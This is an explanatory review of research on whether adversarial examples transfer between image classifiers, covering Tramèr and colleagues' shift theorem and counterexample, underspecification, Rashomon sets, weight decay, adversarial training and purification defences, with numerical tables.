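If two models can learn the same task from different patterns, an attack that reverses one pattern might fool only one of them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, examines a very strong version of the opposite hypothesis, that when two models are both accurate and both easy to fool, adversarial examples made on one will fool the other. If this were true, a model could not resist attacks built on other models unless it also resisted attacks built on itself.

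The hypothesis is broader than the 2014 argument because it covers any two accurate models, however they were trained. Tramèr and colleagues proved a version of it for simple models under certain conditions, then found that it fails on digits with an added cue.

### A shift that fools every accurate linear classifier

Average all the 7s pixel by pixel, do the same for the 3s, and let δ be half the difference:

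δ = ½ (average 7 − average 3).

A linear classifier's average score is higher on 7s than on 3s by 2w·δ. If the classifier gets nearly every digit right, its scores are mostly positive for 7s and negative for 3s, so w·δ must be positive unless a few very wrong scores distort the averages. Generalisation therefore constrains the weights to point at least partly along δ.

The constraint is much looser than requiring similar weights. The linear classifier in the experiment had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with δ, and two weight vectors that each have this similarity with δ can have a cosine similarity as low as −0.40 with each other.

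An attacker can still use it without seeing any model. The attack moves every 7 a distance ε against δ, and every 3 the same distance along it:

r = −y ε δ / ‖δ‖.

This pushes every score towards the wrong label. When ε equals the length of δ, the average 7 and the average 3 both move to the midpoint between them, so their scores are equal.

The shift works even on the two digit classifiers with opposite weaknesses, w + ku and w − ku, because the averages of real digits have no component along u. Two models can therefore share adversarial examples even if the ones an attacker would normally make on either model do not transfer to the other.

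To cover other kinds of model, Tramèr and colleagues write the score as w·φ(x) + b. The feature map φ turns an image into a list of features, and w holds the final weights. For a linear classifier the features are the pixels themselves. For a quadratic classifier they are products of pairs of pixels, and for a neural network they are the outputs of the last hidden layer. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the average features of the two classes. The theorem has two conditions:

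- **Alignment:** the cosine between w and δ_φ, written Δ, is positive and much larger than the model's error rate.
- **Preservation:** shifting the image along δ moves its features mostly along δ_φ.

To make preservation exact, they split the change in the features into two parts,

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α δ_φ + β δ_φ^⊥,

where δ_φ^⊥ is perpendicular to δ_φ and equally long. The condition is that

average of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × average of |β|.

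If both conditions hold, the shift fools the model on at least some inputs. For a linear classifier, β is zero, so the preservation condition reduces to requiring that ε be at least the length of δ.

An error in the published proof makes the preservation condition too lenient for the other models. If w has cosine Δ with one direction, its cosine with a perpendicular direction can be as large as √(1 − Δ²), but the proof uses 1 − Δ as the maximum. With the quadratic classifier's Δ of 0.51, the factor multiplying |β| should be about 1.7 instead of 1.0. The error does not affect the measured accuracies.

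Tramèr and colleagues applied the shift, with a length of 4 (about 0.14 per pixel if spread evenly), to images of 3s and 7s. A person can still easily tell which digit each image shows, although some images contain a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on normal digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Alignment (Δ) | Meets the published preservation condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
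| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The convolutional network has the best-aligned final weights but loses the least accuracy, because its feature map does not preserve the direction of the shift well enough. It still misclassifies 24% of the shifted digits.

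The attack also works beyond images. On DREBIN, a collection of harmful and harmless apps described by 1,000 yes-or-no features, changing fewer than ten features on average cut accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a network.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that any accurate linear classifier and any accurate quadratic one will share adversarial examples when telling 3s from 7s. The conclusion rests partly on experiments, which showed but did not prove that linear and quadratic models without the alignment are inaccurate on this task.

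### Counting the directions two networks share

Besides the shift along δ, a network usually has many other directions in which a small step fools it. Tramèr and colleagues counted them by looking for mutually perpendicular steps that each raise the network's error enough to change its answer. The squared cosines between the input gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so if a step needs a cosine of at least α to succeed, there can be at most 1/α² such steps. One can always construct that many (rounded down, and up to the number of pixels). For example, if a cosine of 0.15 is enough to change a network's answer, the network has about 44 such directions.

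"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" tested two fully connected networks of different depths, trained on MNIST, using steps of length 5. It found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. This is good evidence that adversarial examples fill broad regions and that the regions of two networks overlap.

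The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks with different layouts. Of about 15 directions that fooled the first, only about two fooled the second, although random mixtures fooled the second 63% of the time.

A length of 5 is well above what was typically needed in a related measurement on two fully connected networks. The first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digits in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first, so a step about 20% longer than the minimum needed to cross the first boundary would typically cross both. Most other pairs of models also had boundaries closer to each other than to the digits. But when the attacker started from a support vector machine (another standard classifier), the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger.

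Transfer depends on the choice of attack as much as on the choice of models. Another method searched only the small region around each image in which the source network is exactly linear. It found adversarial examples for 93% of the digits, but only 17% of these examples transferred to the second network, compared with 95% for the fast gradient method. This suggests that the two networks do not share all their weaknesses. Changes tailored closely to one network's local details apparently do not exploit what the two have in common.

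### A cue that only one model can use

For the counterexample, Tramèr and colleagues first trained a linear and a quadratic classifier on ordinary 3s and 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples with perturbations of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

They then added a cue to every image by letting two pixels near the centre take negative as well as positive values. The two pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3, so their product was always positive for a 7 and negative for a 3.

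A linear classifier cannot use this cue. If it gives the two pixels weights a and b, and each pixel is either +1 or −1, the pixels add a + b to the score of some 7s and −(a + b) to the score of others. Any weights that help with some 7s therefore hurt with the rest. The same happens with 3s, so the classifier still has to rely on the strokes.

A quadratic classifier can put a weight directly on the product of the two pixels, which predicts the label perfectly. It could also use the strokes, but training strongly favors relying on the product.

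Some made-up scores show how this gives the classifiers different weaknesses. Suppose each classifier answers "7" when its score is positive. For an image of a 7, the strokes add 1 to each classifier's score, and the cue adds another 5 to the quadratic classifier's score.

| Change to the 7 | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 |
| Reverse the evidence in the strokes | −1 | 4 |
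| Flip the sign of one centre pixel | 1 | −4 |
| Both changes | −1 | −6 |

Tramèr and colleagues report the same pattern in the trained classifiers. Ordinary adversarial examples fool only the linear classifier, and changing the centre pixels fools only the quadratic one. They describe the attack on the cue as flipping both pixels, but that would leave the product unchanged, so the attacker must flip only one. They give no transfer rates for the altered digits. Each classifier is still easy to fool directly, and an attacker can fool both by combining the two changes.

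Models have separate weaknesses only if the cue that one of them ignores outweighs the evidence they share. If the cue added only 0.5 to the quadratic score, reversing the strokes would lower that score to −0.5, and the attack would transfer.

The theorem does not apply to these digits because the feature map no longer preserves the shift. If each combination of signs is equally common, the two centre pixels have the same average in 3s as in 7s, so a shift along δ changes neither the pixels nor their product. But that product now accounts for much of the separation between the classes in the quadratic classifier's features.

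The 2014 claim that complicated models resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data clearly fails here, because the quadratic classifier relies on a cue that no linear classifier can detect. Both models are accurate, so they still agree on nearly every ordinary digit, but what each model can represent determines which cue it uses to classify them.

The example counts less against the narrower claim about two models trained in the same way on different samples. Two linear classifiers trained on separate sets of these digits would both have to rely on the strokes, and two quadratic ones would both tend to use the cue, so attacks should still transfer within each pair. An attacker could also design the attack using a model that relies on every available cue. Tramèr and colleagues expect that if two models were trained on separate subsets of the pixels, attacks on one would not fool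 the other, but attacks on a model trained on all the pixels would fool both.

### Equally accurate models that learn different things

Models that can represent the same cues may still rely on different ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The paper warns that these models may behave differently when the inputs change.

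Sometimes the data more or less force a fault on a model. For example, some photographs of skin lesions include ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious spots. The ink predicts the diagnosis, so the most accurate model on those photographs has to use it. Every good model will therefore probably fail in the same way on photographs without ink. When two cues predict the label equally well, the choice between them can depend on chance, so different models can fail in different ways.

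One example is a simplified neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the second layer. In a mathematical analysis of very large networks and datasets, two such networks with different random first layers have practically the same error on ordinary inputs, but the functions they compute differ almost as much as that error allows. A small shift chosen to hurt one network roughly triples its error and barely affects the other.

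This is a stronger counterexample than the altered digits in one respect, because the two networks have the same design and nobody added a cue. The correct answer is even a linear function of the input. But the networks may be unusually different because their first layer is fixed. BenShmuel traced the alignment between ordinary networks to changes in the first layer during training, which cannot happen here.

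In real genetic data, some variants nearly always occur together, much like the two pixels that are always equal, so a linear model can use one variant from such a group in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, using different variants to represent each group. The models performed about equally well on British people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their performance on people from other backgrounds varied far more and was only weakly correlated with their performance on the British group (a rank correlation of 0.135).

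Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet and differing only in their random seed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

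They also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Pairs of copies disagreed on 50.9% of these photographs, compared with 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. This doubling is evidence that the copies diverged, but they also shared many mistakes. They agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet photographs and were right on only 25.9%, so a typical pair gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. Because there were more than a hundred kinds of object to choose from, chance would produce very few such matches.

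Language tasks resemble the digits with two cues more closely, because researchers can name the cues. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate on the ordinary test. The researchers then used sentences where the wording alone settles the answer to measure how closely each version's preferences followed the share of women in the occupation mentioned. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy, so similarly accurate versions relied on gender stereotypes to quite different degrees.

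Models that learn different rules from the same data can give opposite answers on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models to classify sequences of brackets using the same 200,000 examples. A model could learn to check that the brackets nest properly, or just that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. On new sequences that pass the counting rule but not the nesting rule, such as ")(", models that had learned nesting scored 100% and models that had learned counting scored 0%.

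Only the simplified-network experiment used adversarial examples. The others show that equally accurate models can respond differently when inputs change, so it is plausible that they also have different adversarial weaknesses, but these experiments did not measure those weaknesses. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) treats adversarial examples as a sign that networks have found some of the many odd ways to predict well on a test set.

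Other results suggest that the differences between training runs are often modest. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training went much the same way in all but a few. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of such models and found that models with different seeds converged more reliably on common words than on rare ones. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, but the smaller ones did not. Attacks can still reveal the remaining differences, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports for prompts designed to make a model break its rules.

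### Near-equivalent models under attack

Tramèr and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether any real dataset behaves like the digits with the added cue. More recent work studies this question using the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose performance is within a small margin of the best.

Hsu and colleagues listed hundreds of thousands of small decision trees with nearly the same accuracy, on six datasets covering topics such as loan defaults and re-arrests. They attacked the best tree and tested the others on the altered inputs. Trees that disagreed with the attacked tree more often on ordinary inputs generally withstood the attack better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. On the other two, some trees that agreed with the attacked tree on every ordinary input in the comparison still classified the altered inputs well. Nobody had designed those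 trees to resist the attack, so models can agree on ordinary data and still have different weaknesses in practice, as well as in constructed examples.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ten classifiers to identify animals in images accurately while relying on different evidence (*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*). Each first predicts named concepts, such as stripes or paws, and then uses them to choose the animal. One classifier recognises beavers mainly by ruling out other animals, such as those that fly or have stripes. Another relies on chewing teeth and small size.

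Ordinary training produced less variety. When Feng and colleagues trained models separately from different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between their predicted concepts was 0.80 for one pair of similar species and 0.85 for another. The deliberately varied models had similarities of 0.61 and 0.16 on the same pairs. The data therefore allow a wider range of accurate models than changing the random seed usually produces.

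Hsu and colleagues then attacked these ten classifiers with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% on normal photographs to 44.0% for the classifier under attack and 61.7% for the other nine. The other nine lost 35.6 points, two-thirds of the target's 53.3-point loss, so relying on different named concepts gave only partial protection. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless describe this as poor transfer.

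This may be partly because all ten classifiers share the same pretrained network, which Feng and colleagues froze and adjusted with small added modules. Two classifiers can rely on different concepts and still depend on the same early processing of the image. The experiment had no comparison group of classifiers trained from different seeds, so it cannot show how much the deliberate variety helped.

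Transfer also fails between some models that nobody designed to differ, including ordinary image classifiers under strict tests and some models that handle both images and text. A failed transfer does not mean the target model is safe. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* warns that a low transfer rate may only mean the attacker chose an unsuitable source model. The quadratic digit classifier is an extreme example, since attacks made on the linear classifier do not fool it, but anyone who knows about the cue can fool it by changing a single pixel.

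## Weight decay and adversarial training: does regularisation help?

Weight decay would not produce the two digit classifiers with opposite weaknesses, w + ku and w − ku. Adding or subtracting ku makes the weight vector longer without changing the answer on any real digit, so a penalty on long weight vectors would push k to zero in both, leaving two identical classifiers that fail on the same altered digits. Two people who use the same kind of regularisation will favour the same solutions, which is a reason to doubt that regularisation will give their models separate weaknesses.

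Regularisation might still make each model harder to fool. Adversarial training has opposite effects on how often an attack on a model succeeds and how much of that success carries over to another model.

### How weight decay pulls solutions together

Suppose a linear classifier minimises its average loss on n training examples plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The constant in the score is left out here.) Let R be the length of the longest possible input, and L the most that the loss can change when the score changes by 1. A loss with such a limit is called Lipschitz, and for logistic regression L is 1. Suppose also that the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. If we replace one training example and retrain, the weights move by at most

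2LR / (λn).

The proof is short. Let F be the quantity that the classifier minimises on the original examples and w the solution, and let F′ and w′ be the same things after the replacement. The penalty makes F curve upwards everywhere, so moving from its lowest point w to w′ raises F by at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖². Moving from w′ to w raises F′ by at least as much. Adding the two gives

λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ [F(w′) − F(w)] + [F′(w) − F′(w′)].

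On the right-hand side, all terms cancel except the losses on the old example and its replacement, each divided by n. Switching between w and w′ changes any input's score by at most R‖w − w′‖, and so its loss by at most LR‖w − w′‖. The right-hand side is therefore at most 2LR‖w − w′‖/n, and dividing both sides by λ‖w − w′‖ gives the bound.

In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) use this kind of stability to prove that learning algorithms generalise. A classifier that barely depends on any single example cannot have memorised its examples. The 2014 argument goes in the opposite direction, from generalisation to stable weights. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A very large λ makes the weights stable by keeping them close to zero whatever the data, but the resulting classifier is useless.

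If two people each collect their own digits, their training sets differ in all n examples. Adding up the effects of n replacements bounds the distance between their weight vectors by 2LR/λ, which does not shrink as n grows. A tighter bound holds on average, because random replacements mostly push the weights in unrelated directions. The Efron–Stein inequality, which limits the variance of anything computed from independent examples, implies that the root-mean-square distance is at most 2LR/(λ√n). The two weight vectors therefore converge as n grows, and a stronger penalty tightens the bound.

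Transfer depends on the angle between the weight vectors, however, and a stronger penalty shrinks the vectors themselves as well as the distance between them. The effect on the angle is easiest to see when λ is very large. Every score is then near zero, so every training example pulls on the weights equally hard. For logistic regression with equal numbers of 3s and 7s, the solution is approximately

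w ≈ (1/2λ) × the average of y·x.

This is the averaging classifier from the two-cloud example. It points along the difference between the class averages, the direction Tramèr and colleagues used to fool every accurate linear classifier. Two large samples have nearly the same class averages, so heavily penalised classifiers trained on them point in nearly the same direction. Increasing λ further changes only the length of their weight vectors.

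The bound does not cover deep networks, because their loss is not a convex function of their weights. In practice, the usual amounts of weight decay seem to matter little for these networks. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 ImageNet architectures by how well attacks transfer between them. Changing the starting weights or settings such as weight decay affected transfer less than changing the architecture did.

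### Early tests on digits

Szegedy and colleagues trained three softmax regressions on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay and found, for each classifier, the smallest change to each training digit that would fool it. They then tested the altered digits on the other classifiers and on several networks, including one with two layers of 100 units.

| Digits altered to fool | Average size of change | Wrong answers, λ = 0.0001 | Wrong answers, λ = 0.01 | Wrong answers, λ = 1 | Wrong answers, network |
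|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal digits) | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Classifier with λ = 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% |
| Classifier with λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% |
| Classifier with λ = 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% |

In the table, attacks on the lightly penalised classifier barely raise the other two classifiers' errors above their normal level, while attacks on the heavily penalised one fool nearly all the classifiers quite often. This could mean that weight decay makes attacks transfer more widely, but the heavily penalised classifier also needed changes more than twice as large, which may explain the difference.

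Attacks aimed at the second classifier also succeed against the first 87.1% of the time, but attacks aimed at the first hardly ever succeed against the second. The size of the change can explain this difference. Cosine similarity cannot, because it is the same in both directions. A typical digit needs a change of 0.062 to cross the first classifier's boundary and 0.1 to cross the second's. A change of 0.1 aimed at the second will therefore also cross the first if the cosine exceeds 0.62, but a change of 0.062 aimed at the first is too short to cross the second, even if the cosine is 1.

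The attack on the middle classifier fooled the 100-unit network, trained on the same digits, only 35.9% of the time. Stretched attacks of the same size nearly always succeeded between networks trained on the same half of MNIST. This comparison is loose because the designs differ, but it gives no sign that weight decay made the attack transfer unusually well. The table is better evidence that weight decay makes a linear classifier somewhat harder to fool but much less accurate, with test error rising from 7.4% to 20%.

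Goodfellow and colleagues looked at a different penalty, L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the total absolute weight ‖w‖₁ to the loss. It resembles adversarial training because an attacker who can change each pixel by ε lowers a linear classifier's margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training of logistic regression therefore minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

In adversarial training, the penalty is inside the loss, so it fades once the classifier gets an example right by a wide margin. L1 weight decay adds its penalty outside the loss, so the penalty never fades. Weight decay also overestimates what an attacker can do to a model with several classes or layers, because no single change is the worst possible for every weight vector. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025 was too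 strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients did not improve its accuracy on new digits. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, a hundred times larger than the 0.0025 coefficient.

Training on random noise was no substitute for adversarial training either, because random changes rarely produce inputs that a network misclassifies. An ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

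In adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on normal digits and the loss on freshly made adversarial ones equally. This cut the error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced error on normal digits. Images made to fool the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, while images made to fool the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

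The borrowed attack (19.6%) did slightly better than the attack made on the trained network itself (17.9%), which is odd because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. The fast method probably missed some of the trained network's weaknesses, in which case 17.9% understates how vulnerable it is. The 40.9% figure is more informative. Attacks made on the ordinary network itself fooled it more than twice as often, so the two networks shared only some of their weaknesses. The experiment did not compare two adversarially trained networks, which would show whether this kind of training makes networks share more weaknesses.

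### Small weights without a penalty

Training can favour small weights even if nobody adds a penalty. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, study two-layer networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theory shows where this leads once the network fits its training data well enough. The weights turn towards a candidate solution of a specific problem, which is to make the weight vector as short as possible while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. ("Candidate" because the solution meets the usual first-order conditions but need not be the shortest.)

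Frei and colleagues study data that form many clusters, each with its own label, where the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular. They prove that every network that training can converge to generalises well, however many units it has. They also prove that all these networks are easy to fool, although an equally accurate network exists that is robust.

Suppose the data has 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters with perpendicular centres, half with each label, ignoring the spread within clusters. Each centre is 100 from the origin and about 141 from every other centre. In the robust network, each hidden unit responds only to inputs near one cluster. At a cluster's centre, the score is 2 and changes by at most 0.04 per unit of distance, so an attacker must move the input by at least 50 to reach the boundary. A linear classifier could instead add up all 100 centres, each with a plus or minus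 sign for its label. Its score at a centre is 1 but can change by 0.1 per unit of distance, because the attacker can push against all 100 centres at once. A move of just over 10 can therefore change its answer.

Frei and colleagues show that trained nonlinear networks share this weakness of the linear classifier. The damaging change is a scaled, signed sum of all the cluster centres. If the labels are balanced, it points along the difference between the class averages, the direction that very strong weight decay also favours. The change depends only on the data distribution, so the same change should fool networks that differ in training sample, starting weights and size.

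This supports much of the 2014 argument. Networks trained on separate samples fail on the same change here because they resemble a simple linear classifier. But the robust network generalises too, so generalisation does not cause the weakness. Training does not find that robust network, and weight decay is unlikely to help because it would only strengthen the existing bias towards small weights. The proof covers only two-layer networks and well-separated clusters, and the change is small compared with the distance between clusters only if there are many clusters.

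### What adversarial training removes

Adversarial training directly trains a network to be robust. A variation on the two-cloud example shows how this can affect shared weaknesses. Suppose that only 20 of 784 pixels carry information about the label. Each of these averages +0.4 for one class and −0.4 for the other. The other 764 average zero, and every pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Two people each train a model on their own 784 examples.

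The ordinary classifier uses mᵢ, the average of the label times pixel i, as its weight for that pixel. This choice maximises the average margin minus ½‖w‖². If an attacker can change each pixel by ε, the worst-case margin is lower by ε‖w‖₁, and the best weights become

wᵢ = mᵢ − ε if mᵢ is above ε, mᵢ + ε if mᵢ is below −ε, and 0 otherwise.

Adversarial training thus removes every pixel whose evidence the attacker could cancel (the non-robust features) and reduces the weight on the rest. The results below use ε = 0.2.

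| Training | Cosine between the two people's weights | Error on normal inputs | Error when attacked directly | Error under an attack made on the other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.76 | 6% | 91% | 22% |
| Adversarial | 0.97 | 4% | 19% | 19% |

The ordinary classifiers are fragile mainly because of the 764 useless pixels. Each gets a tiny weight by chance, but together they hold nearly three-quarters of the total absolute weight. These weights differ between the two samples, so an attack that exploits them in one classifier does not transfer to the other. Adversarial training sets all these weights to zero. The remaining weakness is in the 20 useful pixels, which both people's classifiers must rely on, so an attack on one now works equally well on the other.

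Adversarial training made direct attacks far less effective, and attacks made on the other classifier succeed no more often than before. Those attacks now cause as many errors as direct ones, up from about a quarter as many, because direct attacks cause fewer. Ordinary weight decay would have changed nothing here, since it only rescales an averaging classifier. The example is designed so that all the useful pixels are strong. If many weak pixels also carried real information, adversarial training would discard them and reduce accuracy, as usually happens with photographs.

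### Do robust networks use the same features?

Measuring whether deep networks rely on the same features is harder, because features tend to occur together. In Jones's post *a better index of similarity*, one imaginary network detects cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the networks respond alike and appear similar, even though they rely on different features.

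To separate the two, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used image inversion, the method Ilyas and colleagues had used to alter unrelated pictures for their robust training set. If a picture of a toucan is altered until the tail-detecting network's last inner layer responds to it as it does to a picture of a cat, the toucan should gain a cat's tail but not a cat's ears. If a second network also responds to the altered picture as it would to the cat, it probably uses the same features.

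On normal ImageNet pictures, the similarity between nine network designs averaged 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured by centred kernel alignment. On inverted pictures it was much lower, but it rose when the networks had been made more robust, even across different designs. Jones and colleagues conclude that robust training strongly limits what a network can learn. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues independently developed the same kind of measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) and found a similar convergence among four networks trained on CIFAR-10.

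The claim that one robust network can stand in for all the others is too strong. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. On inverted images, robust networks were consistently more alike. On normal images, similarity clearly rose with robustness for ImageNet, but only one of the four measures showed a significant trend for CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet.

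More surprisingly, the robust networks agreed with each other less often on normal pictures than ordinary networks did. Lower accuracy may explain part of this, since networks that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. But it cannot explain all of it, because when Klabunde and colleagues gave each robust ImageNet network a new final layer, all trained in the same way, the networks generally agreed more even though they had become less accurate. So the disagreement seems to arise mostly in the final layer, while the earlier layers have much in common.

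This complicates the 2014 argument, in which shared weaknesses follow from agreement on typical inputs. If robust networks also share more of their weaknesses, then shared weakness can increase while agreement falls.

### Attacks between robust networks

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 image networks on ImageNet and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs. To test transfer, they used 2,000 images to make attacks on four small networks of each kind, then tried those attacks on eight larger networks of each kind. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

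| Attack made on | Tried on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary networks | Robust networks | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust networks | Ordinary networks | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Robust networks | Robust networks | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Robust networks resist attacks generated using ordinary networks fairly well but are very vulnerable to attacks generated using other robust networks. Awad and colleagues report accuracy after the attack, which makes robust targets look somewhat worse than they should because they were less accurate to begin with. Attacks generated using robust networks lower the accuracy of both kinds of target by about the same amount, 51 to 52 percentage points. The comparison still supports the idea of a shared weakness, since attacks generated using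 ordinary networks lower the accuracy of robust networks by only 16 points.

They attribute the pattern to the image features that the networks use. In one adversarially trained network, the pixels with the most influence on the answer traced the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while the ordinary version relied more on feathers and patches of background. A change that damages an ostrich's visible shape should hurt the performance of any network that uses that shape. This fits the results on inverted pictures, although a few example images are weak evidence for a general mechanism.

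The size of the attack is a bigger problem. The robust networks were trained against changes of only 2/255, but the attacker used 16/255. Attacks made directly on these networks cut their accuracy to between 3% and 13% even at 5/255, and at 16/255 the networks had practically no protection left. The test therefore shows how their weaknesses overlap once the defence has failed, but gives little evidence about changes they had learned to resist.

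### Stricter tests

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* sets stricter rules for measuring transfer. The main test limits each change to 4/255 and, for classifiers, uses only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack. The attacker works with one source model and cannot query the target. The attack is ordinary PGD, with nothing added to help it transfer, so success should reflect what the models have in common. For comparison, the researchers ran six attacks designed to transfer, of which OPS did best.

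| Classifiers | Fooled by PGD made on themselves | Fooled by PGD made on another | Fooled by OPS made on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 30.2% (range 14.2% to 42.0%) | 5.8% (range 1.4% to 13.6%) | 5.9% |

The ordinary figures come from attacks made on one network, a ResNet-50, and tried on three others. The 100% success rate for direct attacks was measured only on the ResNet-50. The robust figures cover all 12 pairings of four designs. With so few ordinary pairs, the difference between 2.8% and 5.8% is suggestive at best, but the absolute rates also don't account for how hard the robust classifiers are to fool directly. If we divide each transfer rate by the success rate of direct attacks on the target, attacks transferred between robust classifiers succeed about 18% as often as direct attacks. For ordinary classifiers the figure is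 about 3%, assuming the other three are as easy to fool directly as the ResNet-50.

The OPS column complicates the claim that adversarial training increases the danger. OPS succeeds five times as often as PGD against ordinary classifiers, but barely more often against robust ones. The paper's interpretation is that robust classifiers share their weaknesses so widely that even a simple attack finds them. That seems reasonable, but although adversarial training made PGD more successful, it cut the success rate of OPS, the stronger attack, by more than half.

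A test with two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one robust, helps to rule out shared design as the explanation. PGD attacks made on the ordinary network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. The researchers also marked each pixel value by whether increasing it would raise the network's error, lower it, or hardly change it. The resulting maps overlapped consistently among robust classifiers but not among ordinary ones, and a robust classifier's map had almost nothing in common with an ordinary classifier's.

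The choice of 4/255 matters because results can be very different at the more usual limit of 16/255. At that limit, OPS attacks made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary classifiers 71.9% of the time. PGD attacks made on the same network succeeded only 6.2% of the time, but PGD attacks made on a robust network fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time. According to the paper, such high rates may reflect general damage to the picture rather than a weakness the models share.

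The 6.2% and the 78.5% come from the same attack method with the same limit, so size alone can't explain the difference, and the direction of the change must matter a great deal. But a large change made on a robust network may blur or distort the visible object itself, which makes it less clear that the models share a mistake. Requiring the attack to produce one particular wrong answer is a good check, because general damage would rarely do that. Under this rule, still at 16/255, PGD attacks made on the ResNet-50 never transferred, and OPS attacks transferred 11.7% of the time.

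### Defences that clean the picture

The same paper tested eight purifiers, programs that try to remove an attack from a picture before a classifier sees it. They included simple blurring, JPEG compression and several methods that add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model. The purifiers worked reasonably well against attacks that weren't designed to get past a purifier. When the attacker made the changes while running a different, faster diffusion purifier, the altered pictures fooled the defended classifiers 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of at most 4/255.

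That average includes the same classifier with no purifier. The eight purifiers alone average 79.5%, and the classifier gets about 7% of pictures wrong after purification even without an attack. Neither correction changes the conclusion much. A more serious limitation is that all eight purifiers fed the same ordinary ResNet-50. The attacker therefore needed changes that survive purification and fool one known classifier, which is much easier than fooling eight separate ones.

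The researchers chose this design to isolate the purifiers, and they point out that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer. Attacks they made through a simple blur succeeded only 7% to 16% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers. So the attack needs a suitable source, and diffusion purifiers do let similar changes through. But the 80.4% is not directly comparable to the 5.8% for robust classifiers, because the two figures measure different kinds of sharing.

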